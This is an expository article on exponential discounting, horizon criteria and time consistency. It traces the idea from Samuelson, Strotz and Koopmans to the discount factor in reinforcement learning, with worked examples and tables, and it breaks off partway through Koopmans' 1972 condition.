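# Exponential Discounting and Horizon Criteria, from Samuelson and Koopmans to the Discount Factor in Reinforcement Learning

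## What do a discount factor and a horizon do?

Exponential discounting is a method of comparing rewards that arrive at different times. It gives a reward t steps away the weight γᵗ, where the discount factor γ is usually between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 10 counts for 10 if it comes now, 9 if it comes one step later, and about 3.5 after ten steps. Economists use the method to model choices such as saving. Researchers in reinforcement learning, the branch of artificial intelligence in which a program learns by trial and error from numerical rewards, use it to define what the program should maximize. A horizon criterion is a more general rule for how much of the future enters the comparison, such as the next hundred steps, everything up to the end of a task, or an endless future. Discounting is one such rule, and the choice of rule can change which of two actions is better.

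### Weights, rates and horizons

A reward stream is a list of rewards in order of arrival, r₀, r₁, r₂ and so on, one number for each step of time. The numbers may stand for money, points in a game or satisfaction. The discounted sum of a stream is

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + … = Σ γᵗrₜ

If γ is below 1 and the rewards are bounded, this sum is finite even when the stream never ends. A constant reward of R per step forever adds up to R/(1−γ). *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) works out the case of a reward of 1 per step with γ = 0.9, which adds up to 10. At γ = 1, a stream of 1 per step and a stream of 2 per step both have infinite totals, so comparing totals no longer ranks one above the other.

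The discount rate, ρ, expresses the discount factor, γ, as an interest rate, with γ = 1/(1+ρ). A higher discount factor means a lower discount rate and more weight on the future.

Two other numbers describe how quickly a given γ discounts the future. The effective horizon, 1/(1−γ), is the sum of all the weights 1 + γ + γ² + …, so an endless discounted future carries the same total weight as that many undiscounted steps. The half-life, ln 2 / ln(1/γ), is the delay at which the weight falls to one half.

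| Discount factor γ | Discount rate ρ, per step | Effective horizon | Half-life | Weight of a reward 100 steps away |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 11.1% | 10 steps | about 7 steps | 0.00003 |
| 0.99 | 1.01% | 100 steps | about 69 steps | 0.37 |
| 0.999 | 0.10% | 1,000 steps | about 693 steps | 0.90 |

Small differences in the first column produce large differences in the others. Raising γ from 0.99 to 0.999, for example, multiplies the reach by ten. Rewards beyond either measure still count. With γ = 0.99, the steps beyond the effective horizon supply more than a third of the total weight, and a reward 1,000 steps away outweighs one available now if it is more than about 23,000 times as large.

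Terminology varies. Hutter (2006), in *General Discounting versus Average Reward*, calls the half-life the "effective horizon" and 1/(1−γ) the "quasi-horizon". Boutilier, Dean and Hanks, in *Decision-Theoretic Planning*, call γ itself a "discount rate", so it can be confused with ρ.

A step can also be any length of time, so a discount factor means little until one knows how long a step lasts. OpenAI (2018) reported raising γ from 0.998 to 0.9997 while training a program to play the video game Dota 2. The program acted about seven times a second, so the change lengthened the half-life from 46 seconds to five minutes, in games that average 45 minutes. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) used the effective horizon instead of the half-life, and converted it to time by multiplying it by the 0.133 seconds that each step took. When the researchers resumed training an already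 skilled version with longer horizons, it won more often, up to the longest horizons they tried (6 to 12 minutes), though the gains shrank as the horizons approached that length.

### States, actions and policies

Discounting scores streams, but an agent chooses actions, and the same action can lead to different streams depending on circumstances and luck. The standard model of this is the Markov decision process, or MDP. For example, suppose a robot is in a corridor, two cells from a charger. The *states* are the cells, and the *actions* are "forward" and "wait". Going forward works with probability 0.8; otherwise the wheels slip and the robot stays put. These chances are the *transition probabilities*. Every step brings a reward of −1, except the step onto the charger, which brings +10 and ends the task. The rewards come from a grid exercise by Bista (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning*.

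The word "Markov" refers to the assumption that the next state and reward depend only on the present state and action, not on how the robot got there. Whether this holds depends on what the modeller puts into the state. If the battery could run flat on the way, the state would have to include the battery level as well as the cell.

A *policy* is a rule that says which action to take in each state. "Always go forward" is a policy, and a stationary one, because the rule is the same at every step. Its *value function* gives, for each state, the discounted sum of rewards to expect from there on. Let γ be 0.9 and write V₁ for the value one cell away from the charger. Then

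V₁ = 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × (−1 + 0.9V₁)

which gives V₁ ≈ 9.5. Two cells away, V₂ = −1 + 0.9 × (0.8V₁ + 0.2V₂), or about 7.1. Each equation expresses the value of a state as the next reward plus the discounted value of whatever state follows. The policy "always wait" collects −1 per step forever and so has the value −10 in both cells. Going forward is better in each.

### Ways of scoring a future

A *finite-horizon* score adds up the rewards over a fixed, known number of steps and leaves out any later rewards. The best action may then depend on how many steps remain. Dewanto and Gallagher (2021), in *Examining average and discounted reward optimality criteria in reinforcement learning*, give the example of basketball, where a shot from beyond half court makes sense only in the final seconds. Kaelbling, Littman and Moore, in *Reinforcement Learning*, describe two ways an agent can use a finite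 horizon. It may look h steps ahead, then h−1, and so on until the end of its life. Or it may look h steps ahead at every step, which they call receding-horizon control. In that case, h limits only how far ahead the agent looks.

An *episodic total* adds up the rewards until the task reaches an end state, however many steps that takes. Training a language model by reinforcement learning usually has this form. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) defines the state as the prompt plus the text so far, an action as the choice of the next token (a word or piece of a word), and the episode as one complete response. The reward, such as one for a correct answer, typically comes only at the end. Because every response has finite length, the total is finite without discounting, and nearly all training frameworks set γ = 1.

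A lower discount factor would penalize long responses. At the first token, a final reward R for a response of T tokens is worth γᵀ⁻¹R. With γ = 0.999 and R = 1, a correct answer of 100 tokens would score about 0.91, and an equally correct one of 1,000 tokens about 0.37. *GEM* (2025), a collection of training environments for language-model agents, reports a similar effect. The researchers trained a small model to guess a hidden number between 1 and 50, telling it after each guess whether the number was higher or lower. Smaller discount factors produced agents that needed fewer turns, close to the average of about 5.6 that can be achieved only by repeatedly halving the range.

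An *infinite discounted sum* is the sum Σ γᵗrₜ over an endless stream of rewards. The *average reward per step* is the limit of the total reward divided by the number of steps, as the number of steps goes to infinity. The rewards in any finite stretch at the beginning don't affect this limit.

### Take or invest

A small example shows how these criteria differ. An agent chooses once between two streams. Taking gives it 1 per step forever, starting now. Investing gives it nothing for nine steps and then 2 per step forever.

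The discounted value of taking is 1/(1−γ), and that of investing is 2γ⁹/(1−γ). Investing is therefore better exactly when 2γ⁹ is greater than 1, or when γ exceeds about 0.926. At that threshold, a nine-step delay halves the weight of a reward, which exactly offsets the doubling from investing. Under a finite horizon of T steps, where T is at least nine, taking yields a total of T and investing yields 2(T−9), so investing is better only when T exceeds 18.

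| Scoring rule | Take | Invest | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total over 10 steps | 10 | 2 | Take |
| Total over 18 steps | 18 | 18 | Tie |
| Total over 30 steps | 30 | 42 | Invest |
| Discounted sum, γ = 0.9 | 10 | 7.7 | Take |
| Discounted sum, γ = 0.99 | 100 | 183 | Invest |
| Average per step | 1 | 2 | Invest |

An effective horizon of n steps differs from a lifetime of n steps. With an effective horizon of 14 (γ ≈ 0.929), the agent should invest, but with exactly 14 steps to live it should take, since investing would bring only 10 against 14. The difference arises because the discounted sum also includes rewards after step 14, with small weights, and investing doubles those rewards.

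The two uses of a finite horizon also lead to different choices if the offer to invest stays open. An agent that counts down from a lifetime of 1,000 steps should accept at once, and would have reason to refuse only if the offer first came with 18 or fewer steps left. A receding-horizon agent that always looks 15 steps ahead will refuse at every step, even if it runs forever.

With more than two options, a different one can be best under each criterion. Kaelbling and colleagues give a case in which three actions lead to rewards of 2, 10 and 11 per step, with the larger rewards starting later. Over five steps the totals are 6, 0 and 0, so the first action is best. Discounted at γ = 0.9, the actions are worth 16.2, 59.0 and 58.5, so the second is best, but the third overtakes it if γ rises only slightly, past 10/11 (about 0.909). The third is also best on average reward.

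In take-or-invest, raising γ can only move the choice from the quick reward to the delayed one, but in other problems it can also move the choice back. *Adaptive Multi-Horizon Reinforcement Learning* (Samiei, Precup and Masset, 2026) describes a fork where the left branch gives a reward of 10 at once and the right branch gives 0, then 50, then −50. The right branch is worth 50γ − 50γ², which is more than 10 only when γ lies between about 0.28 and 0.72. An agent with γ = 0.1 goes left because it discounts the 50 heavily, while an agent with γ = 0.9 goes left because the later loss cancels most of the gain.

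### What the number stands for

This arithmetic gives no reason to set γ to 0.9 rather than 0.99, or to discount at all. Writers have taken γ to represent four different things, and much of the disagreement about discounting comes from differences over which of them it is supposed to represent.

The discount factor γ may measure how strongly the agent prefers good things to come early, as some people do. If so, an agent with γ = 0.9 that takes the steady 1 per step makes no mistake, because it gets what it prefers. In *Time Discounting and Time Preference*, Frederick, Loewenstein and O'Donoghue (2002) insist on separating time preference in this strict sense from the other considerations that affect choices over time.

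The discount factor may reflect an interest rate. A reward now is worth more than the same reward later if, as Boutilier and colleagues note, one can invest it. At γ = 0.9 the rate is about 11% per step, so a unit lent for nine steps grows to about 2.6. An agent that takes 1 per step and lends each unit for nine steps receives nothing for the first nine steps and then 2.6 per step forever, which beats the 2 per step from investing in the original sense. Below a rate of about 8%, investing in the original sense yields more. This reason for discounting depends on whether a market exists and what it pays, not on how the agent feels about waiting, so it doesn't apply to points in a video game, which earn no interest.

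The discount factor γ may be the probability that the process survives each step, as when a robot can break down. Later rewards then count for less because the agent may not be there to collect them. At γ = 0.9, the chance of lasting the nine steps until the investment pays is only 39%. Under this interpretation, γ depends on evidence rather than anyone's tastes, so an engineer who learns that the robot fails about once in 1,000 steps should use 0.999.

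A discount factor may instead be a computing device that keeps an infinite sum finite and helps an algorithm settle on an answer. Dewanto and Gallagher call such a discount factor "artificial" because it belongs to the solution method, not the problem. Samiei and colleagues trained programs to collect 40 scattered rewards in a grid, using ten discount factors from 0.5 to 1, and scored them on the undiscounted total. The best results came from γ = 0.938 when the rewards lay in tight clusters and from γ = 0.969 when they were more spread out, even though γ = 1 matches the score. A discount factor of this kind can be judged only by its results. If the designers want the most reward over a long run, and γ = 0.9 causes a program to take instead of invest, the program has made an error by their standard.

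## Why did economists write time preference as an exponential?

Economists explained the preference for the present in psychological terms long before anyone wrote a formula for it. In 1889, the Austrian economist Eugen von Böhm-Bawerk argued that people underestimate their future wants because they imagine them incompletely. He also began to treat saving as a choice about dividing resources between dates, as one divides them between housing and food. In 1930, the American economist Irving Fisher drew this choice as a diagram with this year's consumption on one axis and next year's on the other. As Frederick and colleagues explain, someone may want a little more this year only because they expect to be richer next year, when an extra unit will matter less to them. *Pure* time preference is the preference for the present that remains when consumption is equal in both years. Fisher's diagram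 was hard to extend beyond two periods, a limit that Paul Samuelson's 1937 formula removed.

### Samuelson's measure of utility

Samuelson published the exponential formula in a five-page article, *A Note on Measurement of Utility*. His subject was utility, the satisfaction a person gets from consumption. What people buy shows which of two baskets of goods they prefer, but not by how much. Economists call a utility scale *ordinal* if it records only the ranking, and *cardinal* if differences on the scale also have a meaning. Fievet (2021), in *Decision over Time as a By-Product of a Measure of Utility*, argues that Samuelson turned to choices over time because they could yield a cardinal scale, and that the theory of discounting was a by-product of this work.

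Choices over time can measure utility because adding up utilities requires a cardinal scale. Suppose one plan gives utilities of 4 and 4 in two periods, another gives 1 and 6, and there is no discounting. The first plan has the larger sum, 8 against 7. Squaring every utility preserves the ranking of outcomes within each period, but the sums become 32 and 37, so the second plan now ranks higher. A person who maximizes a sum must therefore be able to compare differences in utility, and how they spread their spending over time could reveal those comparisons.

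Samuelson imagined a person who receives an amount of money S, spends it over a period of length b, and earns interest at a rate r on whatever is left. Prices and tastes stay constant. Fievet reconstructs the argument from four assumptions:

1. The person has a cardinal utility function U(x), where x is the rate of spending at a given moment.
2. The person discounts future utility at a constant rate π, so spending x at time t has a present value of U(x)e^(−πt). This is the continuous form of γᵗ, with γ = e^(−π).
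3. The value of a whole plan is the sum of these discounted utilities, J = ∫₀ᵇ U(x(t)) e^(−πt) dt.
4. The person chooses the plan with the largest J that the money can pay for, which means that ∫₀ᵇ x(t) e^(−rt) dt = S.

Under the best plan, moving money from one date to another cannot increase J. A unit of money saved until time t grows to e^(rt), and each unit spent then adds U′(x)e^(−πt) to J, where U′ is marginal utility, the gain from spending slightly more. The product of the two must be the same at every date, so

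U′(x(t)) = c · e^((π−r)t)

where the constant c only sets the unit of measurement. An observer who knows r and π can now work backwards. For any level of spending, the observer looks up the date at which the person reached it, and the equation gives the marginal utility at that level. Adding up the marginal utilities gives U.

For example, let r be 5% a year and π be 2%. Marginal utility then falls by 3% a year along the best plan. If the person's spending grows by 3% a year, it doubles in about 23 years while marginal utility halves, so an extra dollar is worth half as much to them when they spend twice as much. If spending grew by only 1.5% a year, it would take about 46 years to double, and marginal utility would fall to a quarter in that time. We could then infer that extra money loses its value faster for this person as their spending rises.

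The method requires a value for π, which Samuelson suggested finding by experiment. The observer would vary the interest rate r until the person spent at a constant rate, which happens when r equals π.

Samuelson doubted that people behave like this. He called it "completely arbitrary" to assume that anyone maximizes such an integral, since it makes satisfaction at each moment depend only on consumption at that moment. In 1952 he gave a counterexample: the wine he drank yesterday and will drink tomorrow affects how he chooses between wine and milk today. He adopted a constant discount rate for simplicity "in the first instance", and Fievet remarks that the reader may never find a later version that relaxes it. Samuelson also disavowed any connection between this kind of utility and welfare, so his paper contains no argument that a person or a government *ought* to discount.

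Economists adopted the formula almost at once anyway, both to describe behavior and to evaluate public policy. Frederick and colleagues attribute this to its simplicity and its resemblance to the compound interest formula, since no empirical research supported it at the time. Its standing rose in 1960, when Tjalling Koopmans derived it from axioms.

Samuelson noted a property that later became the main argument for the exponential. His imagined person would make the same decisions whether they discounted from the beginning of the period or from each later moment as it arrived.

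### Strotz's proof

Strotz (1955), in *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization*, argued that people who make the best plan today will not, in general, follow it later, even if nothing unexpected happens. He distinguished two reasons for giving a future date a particular weight. He might care about drinking champagne next September 26 because it is his birthday, or because the date is a certain distance away. If distance matters, the weights of all future dates change as they get closer, and the best plan may change with them.

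The exponential is the only exception. Let w(d) be the weight of a reward d steps away, with w(0) = 1 and all weights positive. Consider a choice between a reward of a at step t and a larger reward of b at step t+1. Seen from today, the later reward is better if a/b is less than w(t+1)/w(t). Once step t arrives, the later reward is better if a/b is less than w(1). If these two thresholds differ, some pair of rewards has a ratio a/b between them, and a person offered that pair will plan one choice and then make the other. Consistency therefore requires that

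w(t+1) = w(1) · w(t) for every t

If we write γ for w(1), this gives w(2) = γ², w(3) = γ³ and in general w(t) = γᵗ. Conversely, if the weights are exponential, moving the present forward by s steps divides every remaining weight by γˢ, so all comparisons stay the same.

The proof does not determine the size of γ, since plans are also consistent at γ = 1, the equal weighting that the mathematician Frank Ramsey favored. It also does not show that people discount exponentially. Strotz supposed that most people are "born" with weights that favor the near future more strongly, and that parents and social pressure teach them to plan consistently.

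The standard formula for weights of this kind is the hyperbola 1/(1+kt), where a larger k means steeper discounting. A reward's value falls sharply over the first few days of delay and only slightly over later ones. Suppose k is 0.2 per day, and someone can have $100 on a certain day or $110 the day after. The table shows how they value the two payments as the day approaches, assuming satisfaction is proportional to money.

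| Days until the $100 | Present value of $100 | Present value of $110 a day later | Preferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 14.3 | 15.3 | $110 |
| 10 | 33.3 | 34.4 | $110 |
| 5 | 50.0 | 50.0 | Tie |
| 1 | 83.3 | 78.6 | $100 |
| 0 | 100.0 | 91.7 | $100 |

This is a *preference reversal*. The person plans to wait for the $110 but takes the $100 when it becomes available. Someone with exponential weights prefers the $110 on every row if γ is above 100/110 (about 0.909), and the $100 on every row if γ is below it.

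Strotz described two strategies for people who foresee such a reversal. The first is precommitment, which means removing the later option or attaching a penalty to it. Thirty days ahead, the person in the table would pay up to about $1 to lock in the $110. Strotz took his nine-month academic salary in twelve monthly payments, giving up interest he could have used. The second is consistent planning, his term for when a person chooses the best plan among those they know they will carry out.

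### Stationarity, time consistency and time invariance

A preference reversal happens over time, but most experiments question people only once. Suppose someone says today that they would take $100 now over $110 tomorrow, but $110 in 31 days over $100 in 30 days. They haven't yet abandoned any plan, and predicting that they will requires an assumption about how they will answer a month from now. Three properties are easy to confuse, and each requires two choices to agree.

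| Property | Choices that must agree |
|---|---|
| Stationarity | Today's choice between payments now and tomorrow; today's choice between payments in 30 and 31 days |
| Time consistency | Today's choice between payments in 30 and 31 days; the choice between those same payments once the 30 days have passed |
| Time invariance | Today's choice between payments now and tomorrow; the choice, 30 days later, between payments that day and the next |

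Any two of these properties imply the third, because the table contains only three distinct choices and each property links two of them. Strotz's proof assumes time invariance by letting the weights depend only on delay, so a time-consistent person's preferences must also be stationary, which makes the weights exponential.

Without time invariance, preferences can be stationary without being time consistent, and vice versa. Frederick and colleagues give the example of a person who discounts at one constant rate in this period and at a different constant rate in the next. This person's preferences are stationary in both periods, but their plans can still change. The opposite case is an agent that values all rewards equally up to day 30 and ignores everything after it. Today it would rather have $110 tomorrow than $100 now, but $100 on day 30 than $110 on day 31. Its preferences aren't stationary,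 but it keeps to its plan and takes the $100 on day 30.

### How people discount

In one of the best-known experiments, published in 1981, Richard Thaler asked people how much money in one month, one year or ten years would be as attractive to them as $15 now. The median answers were $20, $50 and $100. If satisfaction is proportional to money, these answers imply annual discount rates of 345%, 120% and 19%. Someone who discounted at a constant rate and asked for $20 after a month would have to ask for more than $470 after a year.

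Frederick and colleagues review several studies with similar results, and others in which hyperbolic curves fitted people's choices better than exponential ones. Researchers have found preference reversals in both humans and pigeons. But most of the discounting seems concentrated early. When the reviewers plotted estimated discount factors from many studies against delay, discount rates fell as delays grew longer. Once they left out studies with average delays of a year or less, the correlation between discount factor and delay was almost exactly zero. The human studies tested choices made at a single sitting, so they show failures of stationarity. They imply that the same people would later change their minds only if we assume time invariance.

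Daniel Read proposed a different explanation in 2001. All of Thaler's delays start from the present, so a longer delay also means a longer interval, and people may discount less per month over long intervals. Read measured discounting over a 24-month period and over each of its three eight-month parts. People discounted more over the three short periods combined than over the single long one, and at about the same rate in each of the three. *Foundations and Properties of Time Discount Functions* (al-Nowaihi and Dhami, 2014) expresses this property, *subadditivity*, as D(r,s) · D(s,t) < D(r,t), where D(r,t) is the factor people use to discount from time t back to time r. A hyperbola measured from the present cannot produce this pattern. Read's results therefore count against both hyperbolic and exponential discounting as explanations of answers like those Thaler collected.

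Other results are hard to reconcile with any single discount rate. In Thaler's study, people on average considered $15 now as good as $60 in a year, $250 as good as $350, and $3,000 as good as $4,000. The implied rates are 139%, 34% and 29%. In a 1988 study by George Loewenstein, people who expected a video recorder in a year would pay an average of $54 to get it immediately, but people who expected it immediately wanted $126 to wait a year. Frederick and colleagues add that people don't usually think such answers are mistakes, even when someone points out the pattern.

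The size of a measured discount rate also depends on what one assumes about utility. Someone who asks for $50 in a year instead of $15 now may be impatient, or may get much less than 3.3 times as much satisfaction from $50 as from $15. *Association between time preference, present-bias and physical activity* estimated a discount rate of 0.53 from 12,320 observations, assuming that people were risk-neutral, which makes satisfaction proportional to money. The estimate fell to 0.29 after allowing for risk aversion. Its estimate of present bias hardly changed, at 3.13 and 3.23, and was more than five standard errors above zero in both cases. The evidence that people depart from exponential discounting is therefore stronger than the evidence for any particular rate.

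### Hyperbolic weights from an unknown risk

A careful person could have a good reason to discount hyperbolically, even though it can look like a mistake. As the first section described, the discount factor may represent the chance that a reward survives each step. If a promised reward faces a constant risk of disappearing, with hazard rate h, the probability that it is still available at time t is e^(−ht). A person who knows h should therefore discount exponentially.

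In 1998 Peter Sozou considered a person who doesn't know h. Story, Moutoussis and Dolan (2016), in *A Computational Analysis of Aberrant Delay Discounting in Psychiatric Disorders*, set out his argument. Suppose the person considers low hazard rates more likely than high ones, with beliefs that follow the exponential density (1/k)e^(−h/k), whose mean is k. The probability that the reward survives to time t is then the average of e^(−ht) over all possible hazard rates:

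∫₀^∞ (1/k) e^(−h/k) e^(−ht) dh = (1/k) / (1/k + t) = 1/(1+kt)

This is exactly the hyperbolic weight. The curve flattens because rewards with a high hazard rate mostly disappear early. A reward that lasts a long time probably has a low hazard rate, so another day of waiting adds little risk.

The argument justifies the answers people give at a single sitting, but not the reversal. Suppose a person with k = 0.2 has waited 30 days and both payments are still on offer. This is evidence that the hazard rate is low. By Bayes' rule, the person's beliefs keep the same form after s days, but the mean falls from k to k/(1+ks), which here is about 0.029. The $110 due tomorrow is now worth about $107, so the person waits, as planned. Their preferences are time-consistent but not stationary or time-invariant, because they have learned about the hazard rate while waiting. *Reinforcement Learning with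 Non-Exponential Discounting* (2022) also notes that preferences should adapt as time passes and the expected risk falls. Taking the $100 on day 30 would be reasonable only if the person were again as unsure about the risk as at the start, for example, if a stranger made a new offer.

Some evidence suggests that people think about delay in this way. In *A hyperbolic decay of subjective probability of obtaining delayed rewards*, participants estimated how likely they were to receive rewards after various delays. Their estimates fell hyperbolically as the delay grew, and participants whose estimates fell faster also discounted more steeply. This fits Sozou's theory, but impatient people might instead give more pessimistic estimates because they dislike waiting.

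Story and colleagues derive the same curve from the time lost by waiting. Suppose an animal can get a small reward r in m minutes or a large reward R in m+d minutes, and wants as much reward per minute as possible. It should be indifferent when r/m = R/(m+d), or r/R = 1/(1+d/m). This is a hyperbola with k = 1/m, and deriving it requires no assumption of risk or dislike of waiting.

### Consistent discounting in artificial agents

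Strotz's result applies when the weights depend only on delay. Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *Time Consistent Discounting*, dropped this restriction for artificial agents and allowed the weights to change with the agent's age. They write dᵏₜ for the weight that an agent at step k gives to a reward at step t. The agent is time-consistent in every environment exactly when, for each k, there is a constant αₖ such that

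dᵏₜ = αₖ · d¹ₜ for all t ≥ k

To keep to its plans as it ages, the agent must keep the remaining weights in the same proportions. It may scale them all up or down together, because multiplying every weight by the same positive number doesn't affect which policy is best. But if the ratio of two weights changes, there is an environment with one reward at each of those two dates in which the agent changes its mind. When the weights depend only on delay, only exponential weights meet this condition, as Strotz found.

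Many other weights satisfy the general condition. For example, an agent can use the hyperbola 1/(1+kt) as long as it always measures t from its first step rather than from the present. The person in Sozou's argument behaves this way after updating their beliefs. An agent that weights every reward equally up to a fixed final step is also consistent.

A receding-horizon agent, which always looks the same number of steps ahead, is not time-consistent. Lattimore and Hutter describe an agent that counts only the rewards at the current step and the next. At each step it can collect a single reward or move on. The reward is 1/2 at the first step, 2/3 at the second, 3/4 at the third, and so on. At the first step the agent moves on, planning to collect 2/3 at the second. At the second step it moves on again, because it could collect 3/4 at the third. It does this forever and receives nothing. An agent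 that discounts exponentially with γ = 0.9 would collect 3/4 at the third step, because after that the reward grows too slowly to make up for the discounting.

An agent that knows its weights will change can treat its future selves as other players in a game and choose its action by predicting theirs. This resembles Strotz's consistent planning. Lattimore and Hutter prove that such a game always has an equilibrium, meaning a policy from which no single self gains by departing, but there may be more than one. In the example, the agent may plan to collect at every odd step, which gives it 1/2 immediately, or at every even step, which gives it 2/3 one step later. Both plans are equilibria because a self that is due to collect knows that the next self would move on, pushing the reward beyond the two steps it considers. The first self can select the better plan here, but Lattimore and Hutter see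 the general difficulty of choosing between equilibria as another reason to use time-consistent weights.

Small inconsistencies in an agent's discount weights do little harm. Lattimore and Hutter show that the agent's total loss, judged by its original weights, is limited by the sum of the changes in its weights over time. Rounding errors in γᵗ and ignoring rewards beyond a sufficiently distant horizon therefore cause only small losses. They add that game-playing programs often search a fixed number of moves ahead and that this rarely causes serious problems, presumably because few games keep offering a slightly better reward one move later.

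An agent can be consistent without exponential weights, but it must keep track of the time since it started. With hyperbolic weights counted from the first step and k = 0.2, a reward at step 1 has 83% of the weight of a reward at step 0, while a reward at step 31 has 97% of the weight of one at step 30. The best action in a given state can therefore depend on when the agent reaches it. *Decoupling Time and Risk* (2026) compares a reinforcement learning method that takes this into account with an earlier, time-inconsistent one, and finds that the consistent method reaches high rewards faster. With exponential weights, the ratio between successive steps is always γ, so the agent can use the same rule at every step.

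## What do Koopmans' axioms prove about impatience?

Samuelson assumed exponential weights, and Strotz asked which weights lead to consistent plans. The Dutch-American economist Tjalling Koopmans started without any weights. In *Stationary Ordinal Utility and Impatience* (1960), he asked whether a few simple conditions on how someone ranks endless futures already imply impatience, which Böhm-Bawerk had explained by psychology. He found that they do, "at least for certain broad classes of programs". According to Becker and Boyd's *Recursive Utility* (2002), the result surprised him.

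Koopmans followed the example of John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, who showed in 1944 that a person whose choices between gambles meet certain conditions behaves as if maximizing expected utility. HET Website's *The Koopmans Axiomatization* explains that he wanted to do the same for time, starting with only a ranking and deriving from it a utility for each period and a discount factor.

### Five conditions on a ranking

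A programme is an endless list of consumption levels (x₁, x₂, x₃, …), one for each period. Koopmans assumed that a utility function U gives every programme a score, with higher scores for better programmes. Only the order of the scores matters at this stage. Below, (a, F) means consuming a in the first period and then following the programme F. Koopmans imposed five postulates on U and did not mention a preference for early or late consumption in any of them.

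*Continuity* requires that small changes in a programme make only small changes in its score. For every F and every ε > 0 there is a δ > 0 such that |U(F) − U(G)| < ε whenever F and G differ by less than δ in every period. Adding up consumption without discounting violates this. Receiving any positive amount in every period forever, even 0.000001, beats receiving 1 once and nothing afterwards, because the first total is infinite. If the amount is zero, the ranking reverses, so an arbitrarily small change has a large effect.

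*Sensitivity* requires that U(a, F) ≠ U(b, F) for some a, b and F, so that changing the first period can change a programme's utility. Ranking programmes by their long-run average violates it, since no single period affects that average.

*Limited independence* separates the first period from everything after it. If U(a, F) ≥ U(b, F), then U(a, G) ≥ U(b, G) for every other future G. And if U(a, F) ≥ U(a, G), then U(b, F) ≥ U(b, G). A diner violates the first condition by wanting fish today if there will be meat tomorrow, but meat today if there will be fish tomorrow.

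*Stationarity* requires that U(a, F) ≥ U(a, G) exactly when U(F) ≥ U(G). Removing a shared first period and moving the rest one period earlier leaves the ranking unchanged. Someone who judges a programme by its worst period violates this. They prefer 2 forever to 1 forever, but are indifferent once a period of 0 is added to the start of both.

The last postulate is that a *best programme* B and a *worst programme* W exist, so that U(W) ≤ U(F) ≤ U(B) for every programme F. It fails if more consumption is always better and consumption has no upper limit.

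### The recursive form

These conditions allow us to calculate the score of a programme from two numbers, one for the first period and one for the rest. Becker and Boyd give a short proof. Choose any future F₀ as a reference and define u(a) = U(a, F₀). If u(a) = u(b), then a and b are equally good before F₀, and by limited independence they are equally good before every other future. So the first period affects the score only through u(a). Similarly, if U(F) = U(G), stationarity makes (a, F) and (a, G) equally good, so the future affects the score only through U(F). Therefore some function V exists such that

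U(x₁, x₂, x₃, …) = V(u(x₁), U(x₂, x₃, …))

Economists call V the *aggregator*, and it increases in both arguments. The same U appears on both sides because the person ranks the remaining future by the same standard as the whole. The equations for the robot in the corridor had this form, with V(u, U) = u + γU and an average over chance outcomes. But V need not be a weighted sum, and nothing so far implies a discount factor.

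### Where impatience comes from

Suppose a is better than b, and two programmes each have b in one period and a in all the others. The programme M = (b, a, a, a, …) has b in the first period, and (a, M) = (a, b, a, a, …) has it in the second. An impatient person prefers (a, M) because b comes later.

If (a, M) were no better than M, then by stationarity we could put another a in front of both, so (a, a, M) would be no better than (a, M), and so on. However many periods of a came first, the result would never be better than M. As their number grows, the score approaches that of a in every period, so a in every period would be no better than M. But it is better, because the two differ only in the first period, where a is better than b. So (a, M) must be better than M. The same argument in reverse shows that if the other periods are all b, a single period of a is better early than late.

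The argument depends on the claim that the score approaches that of a forever. For someone indifferent to timing, a period of b would lower the score by the same amount whether it came second or millionth, so the score would never get closer. Zdun (2023), in *Remarks on a linearization of Koopmans recursion*, obtains the limit directly from a strong form of continuity, under which programmes are close if they nearly agree over a long enough initial stretch. Becker and Boyd report that Koopmans reached the same limit from his own postulates, which include only the weaker form of continuity above.

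Koopmans defined impatience more generally as preferring (a, b, F) to (b, a, F) whenever a is better than b. His postulates guarantee this only for some combinations of a, b and F, which he called "zones of impatience". The argument above covers the cases where F repeats a forever or repeats b forever.

In 1964, Koopmans, Peter Diamond and Richard Williamson added the idea of *time perspective*. A utility function has this property if putting the same first period in front of two programmes never increases the difference between their scores, much as two trees look closer together from further away. They showed that any ranking that satisfies the postulates has at least one utility function with this property.

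Postponing two programmes can shrink the difference between their utilities under one utility function and widen it under another that gives the same ranking. Suppose two programmes have discounted sums of 1 and 0, with γ = 0.9. Adding a first period with a utility of 5 to both changes the sums to 5.9 and 5, so the difference shrinks from 1 to 0.9. Replacing each sum s with eˢ preserves the ranking, but the difference then grows from 1.7 to 217. The HET Website uses the shrinking difference to explain why impatience arises. Because the shrinking depends on the choice of scale, it illustrates impatience but doesn't prove it.

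### A discount factor that varies

Beals and Koopmans (1967), in *Maximizing Stationary Utility in a Constant Technology*, define a discount factor for the recursive form as the rate at which V rises with future utility when consumption stays at x forever. Under their assumptions, which include smoothness, this factor always lies between 0 and 1, but it can vary with x.

Koopmans, Diamond and Williamson gave an example whose simplest case is V = ln(1 + x + 0.9U). The discount factor is 0.9 at constant consumption of 0, about 0.64 at 0.1, and about 0.30 at 1, so people with these preferences discount the future more steeply the richer they are. A single γ therefore requires assumptions beyond the 1960 postulates.

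Risk narrows the possibilities. Larry Epstein extended the theory in 1983 to people who rank lotteries over programmes by expected utility. Suppose that a shared first period doesn't affect how they rank lotteries over what follows. For any fixed a, U(F) and U(a, F) then rank all lotteries over F identically. Two expected-utility scales that do so can differ only in their zero point and unit, so

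U(a, F) = β(a) + α(a) · U(F)

Future utility now enters through a simple multiplier, α(a), which can still depend on what the person consumes today. Axioms for reward in reinforcement learning lead to a similar form. Zdun proves that α(a) always lies between 0 and 1 if U is continuous in his strong sense, and that people with such preferences are impatient for every F, not only in certain zones. If we write p(a) for the utility of a forever, which is β(a)/(1 − α(a)), then

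U(a, b, F) − U(b, a, F) = (1 − α(a)) (1 − α(b)) (p(a) − p(b))

The future F has dropped out, and the right side is positive exactly when a forever is better than b forever.

In one version of Epstein's model, the multiplier α(a) is e^(−u(a)). Becker and Boyd show that if the person also has a constant probability p of dying in each period, the multiplier becomes (1 − p)e^(−u(a)). This single number combines the effects of the person's preferences and the risk of death, which both reduce the weight of the future.

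### From the recursive form to γᵗ

In 1972 Koopmans added a further independence condition that makes the discount factor constant. Trade-offs between the first two periods must not depend on what comes later, so

U(a, b, F) ≥ U(c, d, F) exactly when U(a, b, G) ≥ U(c, d, G)

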